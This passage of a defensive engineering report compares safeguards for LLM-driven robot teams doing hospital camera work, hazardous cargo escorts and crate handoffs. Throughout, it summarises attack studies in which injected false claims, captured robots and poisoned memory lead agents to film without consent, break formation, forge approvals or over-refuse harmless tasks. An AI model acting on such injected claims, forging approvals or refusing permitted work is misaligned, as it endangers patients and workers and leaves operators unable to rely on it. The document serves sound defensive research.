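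Even among the peer-to-peer tasks, which share a team type, the safest model depends on the task. Against an outsider, GPT-4o's team did far better than GPT-3.5-Turbo's on the warehouse patrol (0.27 versus 0.90, where lower is safer) but far worse on the escort (0.73 versus 0.33). The samples are small, but a builder shouldn't choose a model for cargo work because it did well on a patrol.

### Sensing: permission before the picture

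In the hospital task, three robot dogs could move, send messages and switch on their cameras. The harmful act was to film in a protected place. Deleting the image afterwards only partly undoes the harm, because someone may already have seen or copied it, and a robot's model may have described it in a message to the team. The check therefore has to happen before the robot records anything.

US health privacy rules require hospitals to get each patient's authorisation before letting a film crew into places where it could see protected health information, according to a federal health department reminder reported by the American Hospital Association (2020). Obscuring patients' faces before broadcast isn't enough. The rule was written for journalists, but a robot's camera raises the same problem.

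Refusal by the entry robot's own model is weak protection. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a robot in a simulated patient room, such as showing a patient's health records on the room's television. On average, the models' responses broke medical ethics in 54.4% of cases, ranging from 6.3% to 98.1% by model. Newer models generally did better. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for those with downloadable weights, so a hospital that runs its own model to keep patient data on site may be choosing a less safe one.

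Those were direct instructions, which are easier for a model to refuse. In Huang and colleagues' hospital task, an outsider who made false claims got a team running GPT-3.5-Turbo to commit an average of two of the five possible violations, the first after about 38 rounds. The attack left its prompts about the entry robot's own behaviour until last, so the entry robot may have committed these violations itself. If so, no check on messages between robots would have prevented them.

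An inside attacker did much more damage. Each of the three models' teams committed at least 3.4 of the 4 possible violations on average. GPT-3.5-Turbo's team started committing violations in round 2. GPT-4o's team didn't start until about round 31, which might give staff time to notice, but it then committed nearly as many.

No published test appears to cover a defence at message reuse for this kind of work, since Huang and colleagues didn't try their claim-checking gate on the hospital task. That task also had no planner, so the nearest evidence on planning comes from *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025), which tested 16 models on more than 400 written scenarios. In some of them, a robot had to clear a surface where someone had just hidden something private, such as a surprise gift. The models' plans disturbed or revealed the item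 in 71% to 98% of trials.

GPT-5 with high reasoning did so in 78% of trials, yet it picked an appropriate action every time when given three options. It seems to have recognised the privacy problem when asked about it directly but overlooked it while working on a task. A separate reviewer that checks only whether a plan invades someone's privacy might therefore catch what the planner misses. This is an inference from multiple-choice answers, and newer models may plan better, but a hospital still shouldn't leave camera permission to the planner's judgement.

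A robot has to enter a room before it can film there, so a dispatch gate can block either the entry command or the camera command. Controlling the camera command matters more, because a robot may have good reason to deliver a meal to a room where it has no reason to take pictures. The gate can check the room, the patient's consent and the time. No published experiment appears to have measured such a gate in a robot team, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on what hospitals already require.

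The purpose of a picture is much harder to check. *Vision based monitoring systems*, guidance from England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, covers infrared cameras that monitor patients' vital signs. It forbids care providers to use these cameras for surveillance, including continuous monitoring to protect people from abuse or crime. Both uses could produce the same command to switch on the camera in room 12. If a visitor tells the entry robot that a nurse wants someone to check on the patient, the gate receives an ordinary request for a permitted room.

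Hospital practice suggests that recording the purpose in advance is a partial remedy. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* requires hospitals to define a tool's intended use when they buy it and repeat the assessment if they move it to a new setting. Staff must seek consent from every patient able to give it, and may never apply a technology to a whole ward as a blanket measure. The care plan must record why, when and how staff will use it, and how the patient can withdraw consent.

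For a robot, this could become a record listing the patient, the room, the permitted use and a review date. The gate would allow the camera only if that record were current and a member of staff had opened a matching task in the hospital's system. A visitor's claim about a nurse would then not be enough to allow the camera. A captured robot with a genuine task in room 12 could still point its camera at the wrong bed or send the picture elsewhere, so the builder should also restrict where images can go.

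Even when the stated purpose is false, some designs reduce the harm by taking a less revealing picture. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots run by large AI models, describes a proposal to discard unneeded detail in the optics and analogue electronics, before the signal becomes digital, so that there would never be a picture for anyone to reconstruct. The Care Quality Commission mentions a simpler approach, radar systems that show a patient as a stick figure or a dot.

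Lower resolution is a compromise for robots that need some vision to navigate. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026) found that reducing the resolution generally protected privacy better, but that any given resolution protected it less as the robot came closer. The maximum resolution should therefore fall as the robot approaches a person. Ordinary code can lower it using a distance reading, without any information about why the robot is there.

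Masking sensitive objects after capture is a useful addition for pictures the robot needs. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) conceals these objects in a robot's video as it works, with an average success ratio of 0.97 across videos of different lengths. If masking fails, however, the robot has already captured the revealing image.

Wrongly blocking a camera can do harm in hospitals that use it as a safety measure. The Lampard Inquiry's *Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence Paper* (2026) describes an English hospital trust that installed a camera-based monitoring system as a "safety net" between staff observations. If a patient objected, the care team would switch it off only "if clinically safe to do so". Forced monitoring can also do harm. *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?* reports campaigners' warning that it can retraumatise people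 who fear surveillance, and mentions patients who chose to sleep in a bathroom or corridor.

If staff are nearby, a robot team can resolve this conflict by sending a nurse to look when the gate refuses a camera command. The same response suits emergencies. In Shen and colleagues' scenarios where an emergency outweighed privacy, the main models chose the right one of two actions at least 95% of the time, so they are reasonably good at deciding to raise the alarm. But an attacker can invent an emergency, so a reported cry for help should bring a person to the room at once without unlocking the robot's camera.

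Making the model more cautious instead could wrongly block actions throughout the robot's work. The models Nakao and Takemoto tested refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. When they reminded the 17 least safe models to behave responsibly, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One medical model's refusal rate for harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%, which would make it useless on a ward.

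In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), researchers worked with homes, where there is no nurse to send. They agreed with each family where the robot could go, explained when it would take pictures and provided privacy switches. Some participants still found the robot intrusive. A privacy switch that cut the camera's power would work even after every robot in a team had accepted a false claim.

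### Cargo: zone, load, carrier and formation

In the escort task, only one of the five robot dogs was allowed to handle the hazardous cargo, and the other four had to stay in formation around that robot. Violations included breaking formation and handling the cargo improperly. Mishandling the cargo could cause harm that can't be undone, such as a spill, a crushed foot or an explosion, whereas a wrong turn can be corrected if someone notices in time.

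An earlier study by Huang and colleagues ran the escort with Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model. When tested alone, its entry robot scored 100 out of 100 for resisting unsafe requests. Under attack, it carried out every request it accepted, and the attack took only three rounds on average. As on the warehouse patrol, the entry robot's score poorly predicted the team's behaviour.

In the newer study, an outsider got an escort team run by GPT-4o to commit an average of 4.4 of 6 possible violations, starting around round 4. A slow conversation monitor has little time to work when the cargo is hazardous. Nobody appears to have measured a message check on this task either, and no version of the task had a planner. The patrols offer some indirect evidence about planners, because they also depend on robots staying in permitted zones. In the patrols, a planner acted on or passed on most of a captured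 robot's false reports.

**What code can check.** Cargo is well suited to a dispatch gate, because the important facts are measurable. The gate can compare the carrier's position with a map, the load with a weight limit and the robot's identity with the assigned carrier. For the formation, it can require that

|*d*ᵢⱼ − *d*\*ᵢⱼ| ≤ *g*

for each pair of neighbouring robots *i* and *j*, where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, *d*\*ᵢⱼ the planned distance and *g* the permitted error. None of these checks needs the gate to believe what a robot says about the job.

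The best evidence for enforcing a cargo rule comes from Liu and colleagues, whose gate kept a four-legged robot from leaving until a humanoid had loaded it. The planner couldn't be trusted to follow this workflow on its own. In the test with software standing in for the robots, 3 of 20 plans broke a workflow rule when the prompt included those rules, compared with 2 of 20 when it listed only skills and places. The gate refused the forbidden steps. The difference between the prompts could easily be chance, but the results give no sign that including the rules helped.

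The gate lets the carrier depart once the loading step has finished, but Liu and colleagues leave failed grasps to other software. If the humanoid missed the tray and its control software still reported success, the carrier could leave empty. The gate should take readings directly from a scale under the tray, which would confirm that something is there, and from a label reader, which could confirm that it is the right item.

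The carrier's identity needs a protected record, just as a crate release does. Otherwise a captured robot could report that it has taken over as carrier, and the gate would approve its commands. Only an authorised person or a trusted dispatch system should be able to change the assignment.

Position data also needs a trustworthy source. A captured robot can send false positions, as one did in Gandhi and colleagues' simulation. A formation check that relied on them could make honest robots move to correct a gap that didn't exist. Distances that each robot measures with its own sensors are better evidence.

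Wrongly blocking a command before departure does little harm, because the cargo is still in a safe place. During the trip, wrongly blocking one robot's command can cause the violation the gate was meant to prevent. If that robot stops while the others continue at speed *v*, and the formation permits a position error of *g*, the formation breaks after about *g* ÷ *v* seconds. For an error of 1 metre and a speed of 0.5 metres per second, that is two seconds.

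The gate can avoid this by treating each move of the formation as a single action, so that all five robots get permission or none does. If one command fails a check, the whole group slows down and keeps its shape. This design is untested, and an inside attacker could easily delay the cargo by having one captured robot keep sending invalid commands. Because stopping in a crowd may be worse than finishing the trip, the builder could let the group continue without that robot if enough escorts remain, or direct the group to a safe stopping place approved in advance.

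It makes sense to do as many checks as possible at the loading point and to hold cargo there if evidence is missing, because a delay there does little harm. Once the formation is moving, the robots should normally slow down or call a person if a message is uncertain. The gate should still block any command that would take the carrier into a forbidden zone.

All of this rests on small tests: 20 scenarios with software stand-ins, one real delivery that used both robots, and a simulated excavator that worked alone. Evidence from a working warehouse would be far more convincing, but there appears to be none published for this combination of checks.

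### Handoffs: the record is part of the act

In item matching, the harmful acts were false reports, unauthorised handovers and matches between an item and the wrong carrier. A robot can make a false report without moving, so a gate that checks only motor commands would miss it.

A false approval is easy to reverse until someone relies on it. After that, returning the item may not be enough. If the wrong robot has held a sealed crate for an hour, its return doesn't prove that the contents are the same. Police evidence stores and testing laboratories face a similar problem, so they keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held an item and when it changed hands. A gap in that record can make a sample worthless even if nobody tampered with it.

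Handoffs to people can be irreversible. One of Nakao and Takemoto's instructions to the robot was to give a patient medication labelled for someone else. Correcting the record would not help once the patient had swallowed it.

The planner-in-the-loop team run by GPT-4o scored 0.02 under outside attack, the lowest of any team, with a single violation across all its runs. The same type of team run by GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.38, averaging 4.6 of 12 possible violations. GPT-4o's low score depends on where the attack enters, so it doesn't show that a better model and a planner are enough to protect handoffs.

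A narrower explanation fits the logs. GPT-4o's team was hard to get into, so the outsider's claims seldom tested the steps after entry. Only about 4 of the 57 rounds in an average GPT-4o run took place inside the team, and on average one of the eight robots accepted the claim, compared with all eight with GPT-3.5-Turbo. An attacker already inside the team raised GPT-4o's average from 0.2 violations to 1.8, out of a possible 10. GPT-3.5-Turbo's team was about equally vulnerable to both attackers.

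In planner-started teams, the order was reversed, and GPT-4o did better against the inside attacker (0.04) than the outside one (0.17). There were too few runs to support a general rule about which attacker is worse, but together the two results are a good reason to check handoff records whatever model the team uses.

**Checking the record.** Of the three kinds of work, Huang and colleagues tested their claim-checking gate only on this one. The gate's warnings cut the violation rate by more than half against both attackers. A gate that held back unsupported approvals might do better, but nobody appears to have measured one on this task.

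The verdicts show why records are useful. Under outside attack, the gate marked 12 of 40 messages as contradicted by the evidence, compared with 3 of 266 in the two patrol tests. A false handoff claim can conflict with a stored fact about the item, but often no stored fact can contradict a claim that a zone is clear. Under inside attack, however, the gate marked all 63 messages as unverified rather than contradicted. An insider may know enough to avoid obvious conflicts, so the absence of a contradiction shouldn't count as support for a message.

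For a sealed crate, the approval should work only if the software finds a release that

- names the same crate, the robot giving it up and the robot receiving it
- comes from someone with authority to issue it
- is still valid and hasn't already served for another transfer.

The software should run this check when the approval message is sent, when the planner uses that message and when the grippers move. The first two checks stop false records from spreading, and the last catches a release that someone has since withdrawn. Afterwards, both robots can sign a record of the transfer, which shows who took part but not that the transfer was legitimate.

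A builder can also reduce the number of handoffs. When several valid plans exist, Liu and colleagues' system chooses the one with the fewest robots and handoffs. If Carrier 1 can take the crate all the way, an attacker has no handoff approval to forge. This has no drawback when one carrier suits the whole route, but a drone and a ground robot may have to exchange a load.

For ordinary goods, a false block mostly causes delay. The robot holding the crate can't take its next job, and other robots may queue behind it, so forgetting to enter a release can slow a whole site. The supervisor should be able to enter releases from a phone or handheld terminal. Urgent medicine needs a different fallback, because waiting could injure the patient. If a delivery is refused, the system should immediately call a person who can check the label and the patient's identity and complete the delivery.

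### The first and second defence for each kind of work

A team that does several kinds of work, such as the crate team, which carries cargo and hands it off, needs the first defence from each matching row. Entries marked "experiment" are based on measurements from similar work, usually in simulation, while those marked "reasoning" have not been tested on a robot team doing that job.

| Work | First defence to add | Second defence | What remains exposed |
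|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Dispatch gate that checks place, consent and an open staff task before the camera switches on (reasoning, supported by hospital practice) | Lower resolution near people (experiment on privacy, but not under attack) | A permitted picture taken for a false purpose (reasoning) |
| Cargo | Dispatch gate for zone, load and order of steps (experiment), and for designated carrier and formation (reasoning) | Move or slow the formation as one group, using directly measured positions (reasoning) | False positions from a captured robot (experiment), and deliberate delays (reasoning) |
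| Handoffs | Check claims against item and release records at message reuse and planner feedback (experiment for warnings, reasoning for holding approvals) | Dispatch gate that covers reports and approvals as well as gripper commands (reasoning) | Inside attackers, who still succeeded in 16.7% of attempts against warnings (experiment), and forged entries in the release records (reasoning) |

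## Combining defences without breaking the task

Sensing, cargo and handoff work each need at least two defences. A second check can stop attacks that the first misses, but it can also block legitimate work or damage information that another check relies on. No published experiment appears to have combined defences at all four points in a robot team, so most of the evidence comes from software agents.

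### Thirteen defences on one software agent

The largest test of combinations is *Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that compared team types. It tested 13 defences against prompt injection in 66 setups: no defence, each defence alone, and 52 ordered combinations of two to four. In the main test, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash did banking, travel, office and messaging tasks from AgentDojo, with 40 ordinary runs and 240 attacked runs per setup. Including follow-up tests, the study recorded 26,222 runs.

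| Defences, in order | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| Delimiters around outside text | 92.5% | 11.2% |
| Tool filter, which limits the agent to certain tools | 52.5% | 4.2% |
| Delimiters, tool filter | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Delimiters, tool filter, command remover | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Text marking, text cleaner, action checker, command remover | 5.0% | 0.0% |

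Delimiters and the tool filter worked better together than their separate results would suggest. Adding a third defence, which removes text that looks like a command, made both security and task completion worse. Running four defences together stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks.

Each completion rate in the table is based on 40 tasks, so one task shifts it by 2.5 percentage points and small differences mean little. When the researchers doubled the sample, the agent completed 78.8% of tasks with no defences, 70.0% with the pair and 6.3% with the four-layer stack.

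The loss in task completion depended heavily on the model. With Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the four-layer stack completed 47.5% and 50.0% of tasks, well below the pair's 62.5% and 67.5%. Only 0.8% of attacks succeeded against the undefended DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent, and the pair stopped those but lowered task completion by 15 percentage points. A builder with a resistant model may gain little from further text defences.

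A stack of defences that protects one model can make another less safe. *NRT-Bench* (2026) found that, in simulated control rooms, one set of guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 points with GPT-5.4 mini but raised it by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. A likely reason is that the guardrails responded to structured requests, while Claude more often wrote harmful steps as ordinary prose.

The attacks in the table were fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues also wrote attacks for three complete stacks, using knowledge of each stack's defences and their order, and ran 100 against each stack. These attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against both the pair and the four-layer stack. Without any defence, the attacks written for the pair succeeded 18% of the time and those written for the four-layer stack 14%. The four-layer stack blocked most legitimate work but protected no better than the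 pair against attackers who had studied the defences.

An automated attacker with up to five tries per task also found a way past every combination of defences it faced. Its attack text often looked like ordinary task data, such as a changed billing detail. Such text resembles the false claims that robots pass to one another.

### How one defence breaks another

To explain the four-layer stack's 38 failures, three of the researchers compared each one with runs of the same task under smaller sets of defences. Only 6 matched a failure that a single defence had caused. Another 18 occurred only when the defences were combined. In 12 more, an earlier defence had changed or removed something that a later step needed. The remaining 2 were unclear.

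Further comparisons, including some with other stacks, showed three kinds of interference. The first is loss of information. In one task, the agent had to post an exact sentence to the largest channel in a chat system. A paraphrasing defence rewrote the sentence, and the action checker judged the agent's message against the rewritten version, so the agent posted the wrong words. Giving both the agent and the checker the original request fixed this. The checker also blocked a correct post because it hadn't received the membership lists that showed which channel was largest.

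The order in which defences run can also break the task. The command remover skips text shorter than eight characters, so it would normally leave the title "Help me" unchanged. When text marking ran first, the added markers made the title long enough to process, and the command remover deleted "Help" as an instruction. Running the command remover first fixed this. Changing the order doesn't always work, however, because with two text cleaners, both orders deleted details that the task needed.

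The last kind of interference comes from applying a defence too broadly. Text marking altered the file number "3", and the file system then reported that no such file existed. In one travel task, the command remover stripped the delimiters from 8 of 26 tool results, so those results lost another defence's protection. The repairs were to exempt file numbers from marking and to put the delimiters back after cleaning.

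| Stack | What the repair kept | Tasks completed: before, after | Attacks that succeeded: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text marking, text cleaner, action checker, command remover | The source and position of each cleaned item | 5.0%, 35.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Paraphraser, relevance filter, task reminder, action checker | The user's original request | 32.5%, 40.0% | 0.4%, 0.0% |
| Delimiters, tool filter, command remover | The delimiters | 50.0%, 52.5% | 3.3%, 0.0% |

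Even with the best repair, the agent completed only 35% of tasks with the four-layer stack, compared with 80% undefended. With each of the four defences alone, it completed 67.5%, 72.5%, 57.5% and 72.5%. If the defences had reduced completion independently, the agent would have completed about 40% with all four. The repaired stack came close to that, so the repair seems to have removed most of the interference between defences. The rest of the loss is what the four defences would cause even without interference, and the way to reduce it is to use fewer of them.

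The researchers turned these repairs and a further round of tests into 11 rules, such as preserving the user's original request and protecting identifiers from rewriting. They gave the rules to a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra, which repaired six pairs of defences that had not been used to write the rules. The pairs completed 66.7% of tasks before repair, 85.4% when the coding agent had only the defences' source code, and 100% when it had the rules. One repair made without the rules lowered a pair's completion rate from 100% to 71.4%. Each pair had only eight ordinary tasks, and no recorded attack succeeded even before the repairs, so the results are better evidence about usefulness than about security.

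### The same faults in a robot team

The percentages above won't apply to robots, but all three faults could occur in any team that passes text through several programs, including the crate team. If a text filter at the entry point altered a crate's number, the dispatch gate would look up the wrong number and refuse a transfer that the supervisor had released. The message should therefore carry crate numbers, locations and release numbers in separate fields that no text defence can change.

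A filter that deletes commands would be dangerous in the message channel, because many hazard reports are commands, such as "keep out of aisle 4", and deleting one could send a robot into a spill. Software also has to record that a claim came from a visitor before any model rewrites it, because a later check may be unable to recover the source from the new wording. These examples are inferences from the software tests, and nobody appears to have measured such conflicts in robots.

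Another problem arises when every check can veto a task. Safin and colleagues poisoned the memory of their reviewing model, which then forged an approval in every trial. An independent check just before execution stopped all the resulting actions. But in their other attack, which made the reviewer overcautious, the reviewer still rejected 49% of legitimate tasks with the extra check in place. The later check couldn't restore those tasks because it could only refuse ones the reviewer had approved.

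Early checks should label or hold a doubtful claim where possible, leaving the final decision to the check with the best evidence. Zhao and colleagues' input filter only raised warnings, but they still needed it because a gate acts only after the model has read the text, when an attack may already have changed the plan.

Some layers complement each other. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, giving each robot its own model call stopped one robot's false text from spreading to the others, but that robot still acted on it. A dispatch gate could cover that remaining failure, and the only thing it would need from the first defence is the robot's command.

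### Four defences against four routes

Other evidence comes from a team of six software agents that analysed financial documents. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested 14 kinds of attack across four routes, with 50 attempts for each kind. They added four defences, first separately and then together:

- Message signing let agents reject forged messages, and each message carried a record of its origin.
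- Sanitising checked the format, length and wording of text entering or leaving an agent.
- Tool limits restricted each agent to the tools for its role.
- Traffic monitoring looked for unusual patterns of messages.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The last column is calculated by averaging the other four, weighted by the number of attack types on each route (3, 4, 4 and 3).

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator | All routes |
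|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Tool limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Traffic monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The orchestrator is the agent that assigns work, like the planner in a robot team. Each defence except tool limits was clearly the best on one or two routes and much weaker on the others. The best single defence let 18.1% of attacks succeed overall, so this team had good reason to use several.

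Paul and Nandy give the combined rate as 4.2%, but averaging their figures for the four routes, with the weights that reproduce their 31.2% baseline, gives 3.2%. They don't explain the difference. Either figure would be a large improvement, but they tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are all old now, and reported only the highest success rate among the three.

The 91% drop from message signing probably overstates how much signing would help a robot team. The attacker in these tests controlled none of the agents, and a signature doesn't stop a deceived or captured robot from sending a false claim. Paul and Nandy also tested signatures together with the record of each message's origin, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

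A newer study, *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), found larger differences in how much each defence helped. It tested agents running GPT-5.6 Terra on six sets of tasks. Without added defences, 27.1% of attacks succeeded. Model-based checks inside each agent reduced this to 7.8%, and model-based checks on messages and roles reduced it to 21.7%. Code that checked only routes, formats and permitted capabilities reduced it only to 26.4%. Combining all three reduced it to 4.8%, and completion of ordinary tasks stayed within the range the researchers had set.

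The code in that test could stop a message on a forbidden route, but many attacks used permitted routes and formats. A dispatch gate can also look up records, such as whether a crate has been released, so the test doesn't mean that ordinary code is a weak defence for robots.

### Why the effects don't simply multiply

If defences work independently, the expected success rate for a stack is the undefended rate *b* multiplied by the fraction that each defence leaves:

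expected rate = *b* × (*r*₁ ÷ *b*) × (*r*₂ ÷ *b*) × …

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rates with each defence alone. For tool outputs in Paul and Nandy's test, this gives

43% × (43 ÷ 43) × (9.5 ÷ 43) × (34 ÷ 43) × (38 ÷ 43) = 6.6%

| Route | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| User input | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 2.2% | 1.2% |
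| Orchestrator | 1.3% | 3.4% |

The combination did better than expected from multiplication on three routes and worse on the fourth. But the gap is only about four attacks out of 200 for tool outputs and three out of 150 for the orchestrator, which could be chance.

The MAS-Guard results come from larger samples. For attacks that spread instructions from agent to agent, multiplication predicts 11.1%, and Kachuee and colleagues measured 11.0%. For attacks that leaked private data, it predicts 2.5%, but they measured 5.0%. The formula's accuracy can therefore vary with the kind of attack, even when the defences are the same.

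A stack does worse than the formula predicts when its layers miss the same attacks. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If both miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and the second filter adds nothing. Two classifiers that look for suspicious wording would probably both miss a plainly worded false approval. A lookup in the release records can catch the false approval because it uses different evidence.

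Combined defences work better when one layer makes another more effective. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) tested three layers in a chatbot that searches documents and found that the second reduced the third's false alarms. Testing the third layer alone could not have revealed this. All three layers let through 11.3% of attacks, compared with 22.4% for the best pair.

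Combining defences that work in different ways seems to stop more attacks than combining similar ones. In Chen and colleagues' test, pairs that combined a text defence with a limit or check on actions let through an average of 1.7% of attacks, against 7.1% for pairs of text defences. Part of that gap comes from which defences happened to be in each group. Both kinds of pair also completed fewer tasks than the better of their two defences did alone, by an average of 16.0 points for the mixed pairs and 19.8 for the text pairs.

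### How false blocks build up

Paul and Nandy's sanitiser wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text. Their typical job involved 15 messages between agents. If the false alarms are independent, the earlier formula for blocked tasks gives

1 − (1 − 0.023)^15 = 0.295

so about 30% of clean jobs would have at least one. A site with 200 clean jobs a day would have about 59 flagged jobs. If a person needed two minutes to clear each one, that would take about two hours a day. To keep flagged jobs below 5%, the sanitiser could wrongly flag no more than about one message in 290.

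Real false alarms tend to cluster. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four memory defences on harmless conversations, three times each. One defence blocked the same three of 750 statements every time. In the sanitiser example, the share of flagged jobs could range from 2.3%, if all the false alarms fell in the same few jobs, to 34.5%, if no job had more than one.

When false alarms cluster, resending a message won't help if the defence reacts to the same phrase each time, and one delivery route could fail every day while the site's average looks fine. But a repeated false alarm is easy to find in the logs, and the builder can correct it by changing the message format.

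Stacking defences doesn't always reduce useful work. Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy with all four defences running. The only overhead that accumulated was text use, which was 4.5% higher than the undefended agent's. But two of the four never blocked anything, so the test is weak evidence about defences that act often. The defences also interfered with one another when Bhowmik first wrapped them together. One lost access to the memory and failed on every question until Bhowmik fixed the problem.

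Accuracy can also stay high when a defence removes evidence. One of Bhowmik's defences withheld at least one memory in 14.9% of questions, and a reviewer who audited a sample of 50 removals found good reason for only 2. Most of the withheld memories didn't change the answer. The loss might matter more to a robot team if the missing item were its only report of a blocked aisle.

An attacker can cause blocks on purpose, and each added check may give them another way to do it. Wang and colleagues surveyed 41 papers on defences and found no defence that protected a system's availability, meaning its ability to keep working. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* tested false safety alerts on robots and found that rules in the prompt could reduce full stops, but the disruption then took the form of false alerts and repeated acknowledgements. A builder who counts only stopped robots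 would miss the time lost to these.

### How much delay a robot can bear

In Paul and Nandy's system, signing added 3 milliseconds to each message and sanitising added 12. Over 15 messages in sequence, that adds 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds. Whether this delay is acceptable depends on what it holds up.

A planner that assigns jobs can usually wait for evidence, because the delay is small for that task. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) describes a working warehouse whose software updated the schedule for 100 robots every 10 seconds and took 0.7 to 1.8 seconds to plan their paths. Planners can also tolerate late reports. In simulations with three robots, *IndoorR2X* (2026) found that the longest delay tested in sensor reports cut success only from 92% to 87%, while wrong reports did significant damage.

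A robot interacting with a moving object has much less time for checks. In *VLALagBench* (2026), a robot arm had to put an object down on a target moving at 0.1 metres per second. A 100-millisecond delay in the robot's model cut success from 71.5% to 40.5%. When the target was almost stationary, a 200-millisecond delay changed the success rate by only a few percentage points. For moving objects, the gate should approve the robot's movement before it starts and leave the fast control software to carry it out.

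An emergency stop can't wait for a stack at all. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 80 milliseconds for a robot arm's controller to react and 150 for the arm to stop. Adding 225 milliseconds would almost double the total. The extra space needed follows from a safety standard that *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies to a light curtain, a sensor that detects someone approaching:

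*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

Here *S* is the minimum distance between the sensor and the hazard, *K* is a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, *T* is the total time to stop, and *C* allows for how far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them. Adding 0.225 seconds to *T* increases *S* by 0.36 metres.

Checks that use a language model can take far longer. In *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026), a second model compared each robot command with the user's instruction. This cut attack success from 83% to about 20%, but increased the total delay from under 1 second to 8 or 9 seconds. A cart moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel about 12 metres in 8 seconds, so such a check suits a parked robot waiting for permission to open a crate better than a moving one.

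Some delays grow with the number of robots. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) budgets about 300 milliseconds for the language model and 100 for a gate that predicts where two robots could move, plus about 50 for each extra robot. These are design figures, not measurements. The system also makes each command expire after a limited time, which is useful because a command that was safe when the gate began checking it may be out of date when the approval arrives.

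### An order for adding defences

A defence's benefit depends on which other defences are already in place, while many of its drawbacks stay the same. In the earlier crate calculation, an entry filter cut the rate of forbidden transfers by 27 percentage points, from 30% to 3%. If a dispatch gate had already cut the rate to 1.5%, the same filter would cut it by only another 1.35 points, assuming the two worked independently.

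Let *a* be the share of jobs that someone attacks, Δ*V* the resulting drop in the violation rate and Δ*F* the rise in the share of clean jobs blocked. With *H* as the harm of a violation and *B* as the cost of a blocked job, adding a defence is worthwhile when

*a* × Δ*V* × *H* > (1 − *a*) × Δ*F* × *B*

Suppose someone attacks one job in 100 and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of clean jobs. The filter would be worth using as the only defence if a forbidden transfer were at least four times as bad as a blocked job. With the gate already in place, the transfer would have to be about 73 times as bad. By the same formula, replacing Chen and colleagues' pair with their four-layer stack would be worthwhile only if a successful attack were about 18,000 times as bad as a lost task. Against tailored attacks, the stack did no better than the pair.

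This favours starting with defences that stop many kinds of attack and seldom block legitimate work. For a team that moves crates, a sensible order would be:

1. A dispatch gate with fixed rules, physical limits and access to protected records. It applies to outside and inside attackers, adds little delay and doesn't rewrite anything another defence needs.
2. Fixed message types, with protected fields for the source and any identity numbers. These give later checks better information. Signing can go in at the same time, since it costs only a few milliseconds.
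3. Evidence checks on claims that grant permission, before another robot or the planner relies on them. They can use the same records as the gate, and they stop false approvals from spreading through the team.
4. Separate model calls and fixed failure reports for the planner, if the team has one. These come later because they can reduce the amount of work completed.
5. Classifiers at the entry and model-based reviews of plans. These have more false alarms and longer delays, and they may share the robots' own blind spots. A classifier should normally flag text rather than delete it.

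This is the order of installation. When the team is running, a message still reaches the entry checks first and the gate last. The installation order is an inference from separate experiments, so the builder should rerun ordinary jobs after each addition and remove any defence that disrupts them more than its protection justifies.

Measurements from the team can change the order. The message types and evidence checks should come first if the harm is a false report or approval that involves no movement, unless the gate also covers messages. They should also come first if the gate would have no reliable record or sensor to check against. In that case, a second robot could, for example, inspect the aisle while the builder arranges a better source.

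A robot at a busy public entrance may need its entry defences early. Even if the gate stopped every forbidden transfer, visitors could waste the team's time with false requests, so limiting the messages that the door robot can create would come first. In a closed site where the main worry is a captured robot, entry classifiers could be added later or left out.

If a formation carries hazardous cargo, the builder may want to add a slower review at the loading point before finishing the rest of the list. Once the robots are moving, only checks fast enough to fit within their stopping distance should be able to interrupt them, and the physical limits should keep working without waiting for any other layer.

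## Testing whether the defences work

Whoever signs off a robot team before it starts work needs test results from the complete team with every defence running, because defences that work alone can interfere with each other. They should also set the pass marks before testing, since it is easy to dismiss a violation as minor when it is the only thing delaying a launch.

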